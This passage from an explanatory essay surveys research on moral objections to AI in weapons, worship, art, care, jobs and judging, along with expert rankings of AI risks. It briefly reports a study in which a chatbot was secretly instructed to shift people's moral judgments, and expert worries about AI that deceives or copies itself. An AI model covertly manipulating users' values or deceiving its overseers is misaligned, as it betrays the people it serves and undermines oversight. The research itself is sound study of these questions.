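Secular lawyers have reached similar conclusions from different premises. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The judges held that the state would be treating the passengers as mere objects, violating the constitution's guarantee of human dignity. The case did not involve AI, but a lawyer could extend the reasoning to a weapon that picks targets by matching them to a profile. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report that letting machines decide whom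 to kill might be wrong in itself, even if they obeyed the laws of war.

Public disapproval may also have some legal weight. The Martens clause, included in treaties on the laws of war since 1899, keeps people under the protection of "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Campaigners argue that a weapon could breach the clause because most people find it abhorrent, although lawyers disagree about whether the clause can outlaw a weapon by itself. If the campaigners are right, polls such as YouGov's, in which 58% rejected a robot that decides whether to kill, are also evidence about whether such weapons are legal.

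The roboticist Ronald Arkin has replied that soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear, anger or revenge, which robots would not feel, so a ban might lead to more innocent deaths. Another reply is that armies already kill people with artillery and bombs, and it is hard to see how killing someone with a shell recognizes them as a person. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that a human at least decided to fire the shell and can be held to account for it. But a landmine explodes under whoever steps on it, and the case for banning mines has mostly been about the civilians they maim. If dignity were the main concern, campaigners against mines might have been expected to talk about it more.

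### Worship, care and art

Some people object to AI in a role even if nobody suffers, because they think only a human can fill it. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* warns that people who look to AI for the meaning they should seek in God are making an idol. Many Americans also think machines should never serve as clergy.

Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, compared worshippers' reactions to human and robot preachers at a Buddhist temple that had introduced a robot, and ran a randomized experiment at a Taoist temple. At both temples, worshippers found the robots and the temples that used them less credible, and their religious commitment was lower after a robot's sermon. An online experiment suggested that this is partly because a preacher must seem to have a mind to be believable. This objection doesn't depend on disgust, and it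 might weaken if people came to think that machines have minds.

Views about art have a similar basis. *Defending Humankind* (Millet et al., 2023) found that people valued the same artwork less when they thought AI had made it. The bias was stronger among those who believe creativity is uniquely human.

The most detailed evidence on people's reasons concerns care and other ordinary work. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Why (Not) Use AI?*, asked 197 people about ten uses. It is the published version of the study behind *Diverse Perspectives on AI*. One group of 100 judged AI in five jobs that humans now do, and the other 97 judged five personal health tools. Participants said whether each should be developed and whether they would use it, and explained in their own words why and what would change their minds. The researchers reported averages on a scale from −1 (everyone says no)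 to 1 (everyone says yes), which convert to these percentages:

| AI use | Support developing it | Would use it |
|---|---|---|
| **Jobs** | | |
| IT support specialist | 83% | 89% |
| Telemarketer | 63% | 46% |
| Government benefits interviewer | 58% | 61% |
| Lawyer | 52% | 56% |
| Elementary school teacher | 38% | 43% |
| **Personal health** | | |
| Nutrition planner | 93% | 85% |
| Healthier food swaps | 90% | 79% |
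| Summaries of health research | 89% | 80% |
| Lifestyle coach | 81% | 70% |
| Medical advice before seeing a doctor | 67% | 62% |

On average, 59% supported developing AI for the jobs and 84% supported developing the health tools. Teaching was the only use that a majority opposed. People were happy for AI to take over IT support, so their objections were not only about replacing workers.

Mun and colleagues used the AI model GPT-4o to sort the written reasons into two kinds, and checked its sorting against 100 answers that people had sorted. Cost-benefit reasons concern results, such as saving time, while rule-based reasons concern the act itself, such as the idea that a machine should not do the job. Cost-benefit reasons were more common overall and appeared in 91% of answers about IT support. Rule-based reasons were most common for the teacher (30%) and the lawyer (22%), the two least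 popular uses. People who gave a rule-based reason were about 23 percentage points less likely to support development, allowing for the other features of their answers, and those who gave a cost-benefit reason were about 16 points more likely to support it.

Many of the rule-based reasons were about empathy. One participant rejected a use "because it would not have human sympathy", and Mun and colleagues conclude that participants saw empathy as essential to being human and missing from AI. But they also give "Humans need human interactions in order to learn properly" as an example of a rule-based reason. That is a claim about how children learn, and a trial of AI teachers could show it to be false. So the 30% for the teacher probably includes some worries about results.

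The researchers also had GPT-4o label the moral foundations in people's answers. Care was the most common, appearing in 48% of answers. Fairness appeared in 66% of answers about the benefits interviewer, sometimes because people hoped a machine would be less biased. Fairness was associated with greater support, and appeals to authority with less. Purity had no statistically significant link to support. It came up most often in answers about the food app (27%), which nine in ten people wanted, so it may reflect ideas about healthy eating more than revulsion.

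In Mun and colleagues' study, opposition to AI in ordinary jobs and health tools does not look like a purity objection. Strongly liberal people were about 17 points less likely than moderates to say they would use these tools, although strong liberals tend to care less about purity. Religion was not a significant predictor, but a sample of 197 could easily miss a modest effect. The study did not ask about AI lovers, priests or weapons, so purity may still matter in objections to those uses.

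People with long experience of discrimination were about 18 points less likely to support AI in the five jobs. This is the opposite of the pattern in Bonnefon and colleagues' review. Perhaps these participants were thinking about who would lose work, while participants in the other studies were thinking about who would decide more fairly.

Few participants held absolute positions, as only 7% of the answers about what would change their minds amounted to "nothing". That figure is probably too low, because participants had to complete a sentence such as "It should be developed if...", which encouraged them to name an exception.

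### Is impurity a kind of harm?

Haidt and his colleagues treat purity as a separate, innate moral concern. *Value Compass Benchmarks* (2025) gives the standard description, which traces purity to disgust and fear of contamination and lists naturalness among its virtues. In a 1993 study, Haidt and two colleagues told adults and children in Brazil and the United States stories about offensive but harmless acts. Participants' condemnation of an act was more closely tied to how much watching it would bother them than to whether they thought it hurt anyone. On this account, the 97% who called robot romance unnatural responded much as we would expect people to respond to a violation of purity.

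Gray argues that people judge every wrong against one mental template, in which someone deliberately harms someone vulnerable, and that an act seems worse the more closely it matches. In *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* (2014), he and two colleagues report five studies in which supposedly victimless acts automatically made people think of victims, harm and suffering. Gray and Keeney (2015) add, in *Impure or Just Weird?*, that the purity stories psychologists use are stranger and less serious than their harm stories, so people may judge the two sets differently for reasons unrelated to purity. The same criticism applies to robot romance, which is also a very strange case.

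Eriksson and colleagues' data give Haidt some support. Across the 100 AI uses they studied, the share of people who called a use unnatural had a correlation of only 0.18 with the share who called it risky, which suggests that "unnatural" isn't just another word for dangerous. However, risk is narrower than harm in Gray's sense. Someone who thinks a robot lover makes its owner lonelier, or coarsens society, might not call it risky. People also tended to see little benefit in the uses they called unnatural (a correlation of −0.62), so they may object to these uses partly because they seem pointless.

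A smaller item on the same list, being consistently rude to a voice assistant such as Siri, is a better test. Participants rated it 2.82 out of 7 on average, which is clear disapproval, although only 20% called it risky. If they saw AI systems as victims, they should have objected more to deleting an AI companion that says it has feelings and asks not to be "killed", but they rated that 4.75, which is mild approval. So Gray would have to identify another victim, perhaps the speaker's own character or the people who hear the abuse. Haidt's supporters object that if anything can count as a victim, no result could refute Gray's theory.

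A proper test would require asking the same people about harm, disgust and strangeness separately, which Eriksson and colleagues did not do. Researchers would also need to measure how much each participant cares about purity in general. If concern for purity still predicted disapproval of AI lovers among people who rated them equally harmful and equally strange, the evidence would favor Haidt's explanation.

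Gray's account implies that evidence of harmlessness should soften the objection. Researchers could test this, for example by describing a long trial in which AI companions left their users no lonelier, but they would have to check that participants believed the description. Royzman and colleagues (2015) revisited Haidt's best-known story, in which a brother and sister have sex once with no ill effects, and found that many people who condemned the act did not believe it was harmless.

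Accidental violations offer another way to test whether an objection is about purity. In *When Ignorance Is No Excuse*, Young and Saxe (2011) found that innocent intentions excuse people less for incest or for eating something taboo than for injuring someone. Suppose a woman falls in love online and discovers a year later that her partner was a chatbot. Readers who pity her are probably thinking about harm or deception, but purity is the better explanation if they feel that the affair has tainted her even though she could not have known.

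### Whether repugnance carries any wisdom

Even a genuine purity objection might be a poor guide to right and wrong, but the bioethicist Leon Kass defended such feelings in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, a 1997 essay against human cloning. He admitted that revulsion is not an argument and that people now accept some things that once repelled them. But in crucial cases, he argued, repugnance expresses a wisdom that people cannot fully explain through reason. His examples include eating human flesh and incest between a father and daughter, even with consent. Most people are surer that these are wrong than they are of any reason they could give. If a father and daughter could prove that they would have no children and feel no regret, few people would withdraw their objection. Someone who is repelled by robot lovers could likewise argue that an objection can be sound even if they cannot name a victim.

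The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) that disgust is an unreliable basis for law. She describes it as a fear of contamination by whatever reminds us that we are animals and will die, and says people have always projected it onto groups they want to keep down, including Jews, women and gay men. She considers anger a better basis because an angry person has to say who did what to whom, and others can dispute it. She would still let the law deal with direct physical offenses, such as a foul smell from a neighbor's land. Some psychological research fits her suspicion. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) includes the finding that people who put more weight on purity tend to score higher on hostile sexism.

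Kass concedes that some past repugnance was mistaken, but he offers no way to tell in advance which feelings are wise. People once felt a similar certainty that interracial marriage was wrong. His examples of incest and cannibalism are persuasive because nearly everyone already agrees about them, but there is much less agreement about AI companions.

Nussbaum's explanation does not fit AI perfectly either. A robot has no animal body and does not die, so it would be surprising if it provoked a fear of animality and death. People may instead dislike robot lovers for not being animal enough. Her historical warning applies to AI more easily, because a rule against AI companions would burden their users, many of whom may already be lonely or embarrassed. Someone could agree with Nussbaum about disgust and still oppose AI judges and autonomous weapons, because a defendant or a target is an identifiable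 person with a complaint that others can examine.

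## Whether objections survive better performance

People who reject AI judges may expect them to decide badly, or they may think that no machine should judge a person, however well it does so. In an ordinary poll, both groups give the same answer. Researchers can separate them by asking people to imagine that, for the same use, the AI is more accurate, safer or cheaper than a human, and seeing who still objects. People who drop their objection were worried about results, which is roughly what experts estimate when they rank risks. Psychologists call the attitude of those who still object consequence insensitivity, which means they say their opposition would stay the same even if the AI proved safe and beneficial.

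Asking people whether something is wrong in principle does not show whether they would still object if it worked better. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, measured principled opposition with three statements: that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using them is morally unacceptable. Someone could agree with all three because they expect such weapons to kill the wrong people. The researchers acknowledge that detecting this kind of opposition would take questions that vary how well the weapons perform, how many civilians they harm and whether they are legal.

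### 940 occupations

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tested whether objections survive better performance across most kinds of paid work. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* summarizes their October 2025 working paper, *Performance or Principle*. They surveyed 2,357 American adults, who rated a sample of jobs from a list of 940. Participants rated each job twice, first for current AI and then for an imagined AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost. Public support for automation rose from 30% of the occupations with current AI to 58% with the better, cheaper AI.

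Friis and Riley also developed a scale from 1 to 7 for moral repugnance, the view that using AI for a job is wrong in itself, whatever the benefits. It draws on ideas of human dignity, betrayal and absolute prohibition. Roth's post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* gives the scores for ten occupations:

| More repugnant | Score (1–7) | Less repugnant | Score (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
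| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

About 12% of occupations remained off-limits however good the AI was supposed to be. Most of the examples involve care, therapy or spiritual leadership, but athletes are an exception. Few people would say a sprinting robot defiles anyone. Cars are already faster than sprinters, yet nobody thinks they do a sprinter's job better, because the point of the job is that a person does it. Some of the objection to AI clergy may also come from wanting a person to do the job.

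Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance to AI at work is about performance and will fade as the technology improves. Their figures only partly support this. In their data, the public supports automating 58% of occupations when AI is better and cheaper, and finds automating 12% repugnant. For the remaining 30% or so, people would keep humans in the job without finding the alternative repugnant. They may worry about the workers or prefer dealing with a person. *Harvard Found The Public Has Little Objection To AI*, an article in the trade publication Search Engine Journal, reports that people were morally ambivalent about 42% of occupations.

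The survey collected 23,570 ratings, or ten jobs per participant and only about 25 participants per job. That is enough to distinguish jobs rated as differently as clergy and file clerks, but not to establish that clergy rank above childcare workers. The imagined AI was both better and cheaper, so the survey can't show whether performance or cost changed people's minds. Because the same people answered about current AI and then about superior AI, some may have guessed that the researchers expected a change and adjusted their answers to match.

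Friis and Riley call jobs such as school psychologist and fraud examiner "moral friction zones", where AI is capable but people reject it. In "latent zones", such as cashier and conveyor operator jobs, people would accept more automation than AI can yet deliver. Occupations where people resist AI tend to pay more and to employ more White people and more women. Moral objections would therefore protect many relatively well-paid workers while cashiers lost their jobs. Friis and Riley think this could widen economic and racial inequality, even as it narrowed some gaps between men and women.

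### Opponents who would not change their minds

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by the psychologists Victória Oldemburgo de Mello, Yoel Inbar, Michael Inzlicht and others, seems to contradict Friis and Riley. Its newest version reports four sets of studies on whether people have moralized AI, meaning that they have come to see it as a matter of right and wrong rather than of taste or practicality.

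The researchers began with 69,890 news headlines published in the United States from 2018 to 2024, according to a summary of the paper in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026). Headlines about AI used about as much moral language as those about vaccines and genetically modified organisms, and their use of it rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. This is evidence about how journalists write, and a headline about a deepfake scandal will contain moral words even if its readers have no objection to AI.

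They then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Between 6% and 44% of people opposed a given use, and most of those opponents gave answers that suggested an absolute stance. These opponents said their opposition would not depend on the benefits. They considered a little of the use as wrong as a lot, as Baron and Leshner's respondents did with forests, and they thought it was wrong everywhere and for everyone. An early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* had found that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for three of the four uses it covered (AI art, AI companions and legal AI), but not for the fourth.

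When the researchers asked opponents for their reasons, those who moralized AI mostly gave practical ones. The researchers suspect that the moral reaction comes first and the reasons later. That could be true, but people may also give a stranger practical reasons because they expect those to be more persuasive. Someone who thinks AI art is both theft and ugly may mention only the ugliness. On Gray's theory of morality, a person who cites harms is describing the moral objection itself.

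In the last study, the researchers went back to earlier participants 75 and 573 days later and gave them a grading task in which using AI would have benefited them. People who had moralized AI more in the first surveys used it less. Use was 42% lower with an increase of one standard deviation in moralization, which is roughly the difference between an average person and someone who moralizes AI more than five in six people do.

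This is the best evidence that the moral answers predict behavior, since these participants passed up a real benefit, in some cases more than a year after answering the survey. It is weaker evidence that their objections are absolute, because they still used AI about six times for every ten times other people did. They may never have objected to AI for grading in particular, though, and a person can think having an AI lover is wrong while feeling only a mild distaste for other uses.

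### Counting jobs and counting opponents

Friis and Riley report that resistance mostly fades when AI improves, while Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues report that most opponents would not change their minds. Both findings can be right because the first study counts the occupations where resistance fades, while the second counts the opponents who keep objecting.

Suppose researchers ask 100 people about AI tax advisers. With today's AI, 45 approve and 55 object. Of the 55, 30 say no benefit would change their minds, and the other 25 approve once they hear that the AI is better and cheaper. Support rises from 45 to 70, so a study of occupations would class tax advice as a job where resistance was about performance. A study of opponents would find from the same answers that most of them, 30 out of 55, would object whatever the benefit.

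For most uses, the share of people who would object however well AI performed is probably modest. "Most opponents" means more than half, so if 6% of people oppose a use, between 3% and 6% of the public would reject it regardless of performance. If 44% oppose it, the range is 22% to 44%. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, which introduces Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), Inzlicht stresses that the people who moralize AI are a minority, however much coverage they get. But a fifth of the public would be a large minority, and its members may care more than the people who would accept the technology.

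The studies also asked about different uses of AI. Most of Friis and Riley's 940 occupations are ordinary jobs that few people have moral feelings about, while the other study included AI art and AI companions, which are among the most disputed uses. The results agree better where the subjects overlap. Friis and Riley's participants found AI therapists and AI hearing officers repugnant, and opponents of AI companions and legal AI in the other study mostly ignored risks and benefits.

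### One attitude and five qualities

Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues also used structural equation modeling, which tests whether a few hidden causes could explain people's answers to many questions. A model with a single hidden cause fitted best. People who condemned AI art, for example, also tended to condemn AI companions, legal tools and chatbots. The researchers think these judgments reflect a general moral feeling about AI rather than a separate weighing of risks and benefits for each use.

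Eriksson and colleagues, by contrast, needed five qualities to predict ratings of 100 uses, and those qualities were fairly independent of one another, with an average absolute correlation of 0.26 between pairs. Participants rated letting AI decide to launch conventional weapons as the riskiest use, with 97% calling it risky. They rated feeding an AI false data to bias its results as the most dishonest, with 95% calling it dishonest.

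But the one factor describes how people differ, while the five qualities describe how uses differ. In school, students who do well in history tend to do well in chemistry, so a single measure of ability captures much of the difference between students, but some exams are still harder than others for several unrelated reasons, such as length or obscure questions. Similarly, some people may be harsher about AI in general while nearly everyone is harsher about nuclear launches than about grocery orders. Each participant rated a random dozen uses, so to account for differences between uses, Eriksson and colleagues measured how accepting each person was overall by subtracting the average rating of those uses from the person's own average.

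A single factor doesn't have to be a moral one, though. Someone who distrusts technology companies, or believes that AI usually gets things wrong, would also give low ratings to AI art, companions and legal tools. The evidence for a moral factor comes mostly from questions about whether benefits would change people's minds, so its strength depends heavily on whether people answer those questions accurately.

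Eriksson and colleagues' results suggest that consequences matter a great deal to the public as a whole. Risk and benefit alone accounted for most of the differences in average ratings between uses. We would not expect this if most disapproval ignored risk and benefit, but we would if a minority of people objected regardless and everyone else weighed the risks against the benefits.

### What a refusal is worth

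Survey respondents can easily say that no evidence would change their mind, and they may say it to express how much they hate something. Inbar ran into this problem with a 2016 study of genetically modified food that he wrote with Sydney Scott and Paul Rozin. In that study, 64% of Americans opposed the food, and 71% of those opponents said it should be prohibited no matter what the risks and benefits were. In 2020, Edward Royzman and colleagues, who had already questioned whether people believe Haidt's stories about harmless incest, replied that concern about consequences could explain much of this apparent absolutism.

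The wording of a question can change the answer drastically. Mun and colleagues asked a question that invited exceptions and got very few absolute refusals. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues got many from people who had already declared themselves opponents. Neither result reliably predicts how many people would keep refusing if they faced a real choice.

People may also refuse to believe the hypothetical. In Bansak and Paulson's *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers (Extended Abstract)*, 9,000 respondents chose between pairs of decision-makers for either bank loans or pretrial release. The descriptions randomly varied whether each decision-maker was a human or an algorithm and how it scored on three performance measures, so the researchers could estimate how much being human counted when performance was equal. According to Search Engine Journal, it was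 worth 4.3 percentage points for loans and 7.6 points for pretrial release, a modest advantage that better performance could easily outweigh.

Respondents' choices also varied with their existing beliefs about algorithms. Among those who thought algorithms generally did these tasks better, 56% chose the algorithm for pretrial release and 54% chose it for loans. Among those who thought humans did them better, 63% chose the human for pretrial release and 59% for loans. Search Engine Journal takes this as proof that the preference for humans follows from beliefs about competence and isn't a moral stance. But respondents had been shown performance figures, so their general beliefs should have mattered little. Perhaps they discounted the figures, or perhaps those who disliked algorithms for moral reasons also convinced themselves that algorithms performed badly.

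If people do discount what researchers tell them, some refusals that seem absolute are really doubts about accuracy. For example, *Humans feel too special for machines to score their morals* found that people's dislike of AI scoring their moral character, which looks like an objection of principle, was related to how accurate they expected the scoring to be. People also overestimated how unusual their own moral outlook was, and they thought AI would do worse with unusual people. Someone who reasons this way could accept that a machine is more accurate on average and still expect it to be wrong about them.

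"Better" is also ambiguous. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, discuss the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an AI can become more intelligent without becoming more moral. A respondent who hears that an AI outperforms therapists may picture one that is very good at keeping patients talking for its owner's benefit. This respondent's refusal would reflect a worry about alignment, but survey researchers would probably classify it as repugnance.

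Moral judgments can also shift after very little argument. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), people rated an immoral event from 1 to 9, then talked for about five minutes with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating. It argued for a lower rating if theirs was above the midpoint, and raised foreseeable harms and neglected alternatives to push the rating up if it was below. The study reported lasting changes in people's moral values. A shift on a nine-point scale isn't the same as abandoning an absolute rule, and the events were not uses of AI, but the study makes it harder to take people's word about what could change their minds. It also suggests that moral judgments can become more severe as easily as more lenient.

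Evidence from real rather than hypothetical improvements in AI goes against Friis and Riley. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two waves of a Swiss survey, conducted before and after tools like ChatGPT became widespread. Respondents in both waves judged the same seven scenarios. Although AI had improved greatly, average acceptance fell significantly in five of them. The share of answers calling a use "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.87% to 30.09%, while "definitely acceptable" fell from 13.07% to 10.47%. Decisions about releasing prisoners, stopping therapy and hiring were the least accepted in both waves. Absolute rejection also grew for milder uses, such as detecting fake news and setting insurance premiums.

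A better chatbot doesn't make a program that predicts reoffending more accurate, so respondents may not have believed that AI had improved at these tasks. Some probably trusted all AI less after seeing chatbots invent facts. Still, better models have not so far brought the public acceptance that the Harvard Business School AI Institute tells business leaders to expect. People asked in a survey to imagine a superior AI don't have to consider the layoffs, scams and unwanted features that have come with real AI.

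### An experiment with real donations

An experiment on AI weapons and AI judges could answer several of these doubts. Chan and Kurtis (2026) registered the study, *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, in a public registry for economists' trials in May 2026. They intended to survey about 1,500 American adults in the second half of that month but have posted no results in the registry, so what follows describes only the design.

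Chan and Kurtis randomly assign participants to four groups of 375. Two groups consider AI weapons and two consider AI judges. Within each pair, one group reads about a system that acts alone, and the other about a system in which a human authorizes each decision or can override it. Participants first choose between the existing human system and the AI system when neither has a stated advantage.

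The researchers then improve the AI step by step, by 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. Anyone who still refuses is offered improvements of 40%, 50%, 75% and 100%. A participant's switching point is the smallest improvement at which they accept the AI, and someone who refuses every offer is a "never-switcher". Participants do this separately for three kinds of improvement. For weapons these are military success, protection of civilians and cost, and for judges they are public safety, equal treatment of different groups and cost. This lets the researchers separate quality from price, which Friis and Riley combined.

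Chan and Kurtis's study also tests Tetlock's account of sacred values. If people hold a defendant's dignity sacred, they should be especially unwilling to accept an AI judge because it saves money. They should be somewhat more willing if it treats Black and white defendants more equally, because that trades one sacred value against another. Chan and Kurtis plan to compare the share of never-switchers for cost with the shares for the other two improvements. They also ask how much worse people would let a system become in one respect in exchange for a gain in another.

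To find out whether opponents mean what they say, the researchers have set aside $100 for an organization that campaigns against AI in the relevant field. For weapons it is Stop Killer Robots, and for judges the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. Participants can leave the donation alone, change it, or let a computer choose at random. Changing it reduces their own bonus:

| Participant's choice | Donation | Participant's bonus |
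|---|---|---|
| Cancel | $0 | $0 |
| Reduce | $50 | $0.50 |
| Keep | $100 | $0.75 |
| Increase | $150 | $0.50 |
| Double | $200 | $0 |

Doubling the donation means giving up 75 cents, and the researchers will carry out the choice of only one participant, drawn at random. With 1,500 participants, the expected cost is a twentieth of a cent. Moving $100 to the campaign for 75 cents is a good deal for an opponent of killer robots. The task should therefore separate people who care a little from people who don't care at all, but it can't distinguish a mild preference from a value someone would never trade.

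Chan and Kurtis give participants another reason to take the survey seriously by telling them that a letter will summarize the results for politicians, judicial authorities or military leaders. The letter could also encourage exaggeration. An opponent who would accept an AI judge that was 50% better has an incentive to refuse every offer, because a high share of people who never switch would look more impressive in the letter.

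Some never-switchers may prefer the human system because it is the one they have. The survey describes it as the status quo, so a preference for humans would look the same as a preference for existing arrangements. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers* describes a study that avoided this problem by randomly choosing whether a human or an algorithm would decide by default. About 4,000 people faced a decision such as a bank loan or a fine in traffic court, and they learned the cost, speed and accuracy of each option before choosing whether to switch.

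Another weakness of the planned index of moral repugnance is that it averages answers to eight questions, which cover vulnerability to cyberattack and the danger of escalation as well as dignity, accountability and moral agency. A participant who only fears that hackers will seize a weapon would therefore score higher for repugnance. Chan and Kurtis can at least analyze the eight answers separately.

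The comparison between autonomous and supervised systems may be the most useful part for lawmakers. If many people refuse an autonomous AI judge however well it performs but accept one that a human can overrule, they object to a machine making the final decision, and a law requiring human review could satisfy them. The Rutgers results on parole suggest that many would refuse even with human review.

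## How experts rank AI risks

Experts who rank AI risks have to consider only results, unlike people who would refuse an AI judge however well it performed. The experts' rankings still differ because researchers recruit different kinds of experts and ask them different questions.

### The Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues took their 24 risks from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) database that condenses 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. They questioned 272 experts in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. To qualify, a person needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The experts came from 37 countries, though 79% were from Europe or North America. Most worked at universities or other research organizations, and only nine worked for a company that builds the most advanced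 AI.

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 120 people rated dangerous capabilities and just 34 rated environmental harm. They judged each risk under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

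| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

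Only 0.05 points separate the five risks, so their order means very little. Some also overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" covers what AI systems can do, such as deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from a criminal, a misaligned system or an accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to attack others. The researchers acknowledge that an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs in both.

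False information ranks fifth despite a much lower chance of catastrophe than the others. The average covers all five levels, so a risk can score highly if it is very likely to do moderate damage. Without the 12.8% probability that experts gave level 5, their ratings of false information average about 3.2, compared with about 3.1 for dangerous capabilities. Level 3 means up to 99 deaths or up to $100 million in losses.

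Misalignment, the main target of alignment policy, is outside the top five risks by severity. Experts gave it roughly a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual, close to the figure for competitive dynamics and above that for false information. Dangerous capabilities, at the top of the list, covers some of the same worry because it includes what a misaligned system might do with those capabilities. Experts disagreed about misalignment more than about most risks. One predicted that by 2030 AI could carry out engineering tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, which would let it sustain attacks on critical infrastructure. Others denied that AI systems have goals of their own, and one argued that any harm would come from the human values built into them.

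"Overreliance and unsafe use", which includes emotional dependence on AI and inappropriate relationships with it, ranks 20th, near the bottom. The welfare of AI systems, which the scale could not properly capture, also got low ratings.

With mitigations, experts rated every risk less severe, by 0.36 to 0.53 points on average, and the order of the risks changed. The estimated chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by more than half. Environmental harm, at 12%, matched dangerous capabilities and weapons, although its figure comes from 34 people who had named it as a field they knew. Inequality and unemployment followed at 11%. Experts may have thought that some risks are easier to reduce than others, but Saeri and colleagues point out that a risk with a high starting figure also has further to fall. The experts may also have imagined different measures, because the researchers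 described the mitigations in a single sentence. They kept it short for fear that a detail such as a percentage of national income would anchor the experts on a number nobody could interpret.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses counts as a catastrophe, so an expert could give a high figure for catastrophe without expecting many deaths. One panelist calculated that a million software engineers on $100,000 a year being out of work for a year would count, even if AI made society better off overall.

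Several panelists took the threshold to mean $20 billion a year for five years and thought AI-assisted fraud or hacking had already passed it. Their view has some basis, since in 2025 the FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). However, that total includes crimes that did not involve AI.

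Another panelist asked what the harm should be compared with, which the severity scale has no way to record. Some formulas overestimate kidney function in certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die. But if the alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance won't cover, they might be no better off without the formula.

Saeri and colleagues tested the scale on six experts, who thought aloud as they filled it in. As a result, the researchers raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion. This left no level for losses between those two figures, but they judged that adding a sixth level would burden the experts more than it would improve the results. They argue that they needed a scale, even a rough one, to compare such different harms.

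They also defend surveying specialists rather than forecasters with a proven record, arguing that telling 24 technical risks apart takes detailed knowledge. They concede that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Asking people only about their own fields may have raised the figures further.

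Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues reject that inference because they did not ask about the combined chance and the catastrophes are probably correlated. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, the team argues that most established risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. The frameworks cited in the paper include American dam safety guidelines. But engineers know a good deal about how dams fail, whereas the researchers say the Delphi percentages summarize expert beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

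### Severity and worry

Saeri and colleagues also showed all 272 experts the full list and asked each to choose up to three risks that concerned them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by power centralization (23.5%) and deliberate disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and "loss of consensus reality", in which AI-made bubbles leave people unable to agree on basic facts, were each chosen by 21.6%. If everyone had chosen three at random, each risk would have been picked by 12.5% of the panel. Competitive dynamics and false information were in the top five by severity but not by this measure.

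Overreliance rose from 20th in the severity ratings to eighth in the vote. The researchers suggest that some risks may stand out more to people outside the relevant field, or that experts care about things the severity scale doesn't capture. Comments from the panel support the second explanation. One expert described overreliance as a gradual loss of judgment that nobody notices until it is very hard to reverse. Such a harm has no death toll or date, and Saeri and colleagues admit that experts may find it easier to imagine a security disaster reaching their thresholds than a slow social change. The two rankings also came from different groups, since everyone could vote for overreliance but only the 111 who claimed to know the subject could rate its severity.

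The panel agreed more about who should act. Experts held the developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies, most responsible for nearly every risk. They rated users and the wider public as the most vulnerable but only minimally or moderately responsible. A few disagreed, including one who compared a regulator to a judge, who holds criminals to account but is not responsible for their crimes. Another argued that users must answer for misuse, because knife makers liable for stabbings would sell only blunt knives. Saeri and colleagues observe that disagreements about responsibility are mostly about values, so more data would not settle them.

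### What researchers write when nobody gives them a list

The Delphi experts could only choose among 24 risks that the researchers had named in advance. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, tried the opposite approach. Their team at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020 and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They then sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into about 50 categories, with up to three labels for each answer. These are some of the results:

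| Biggest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
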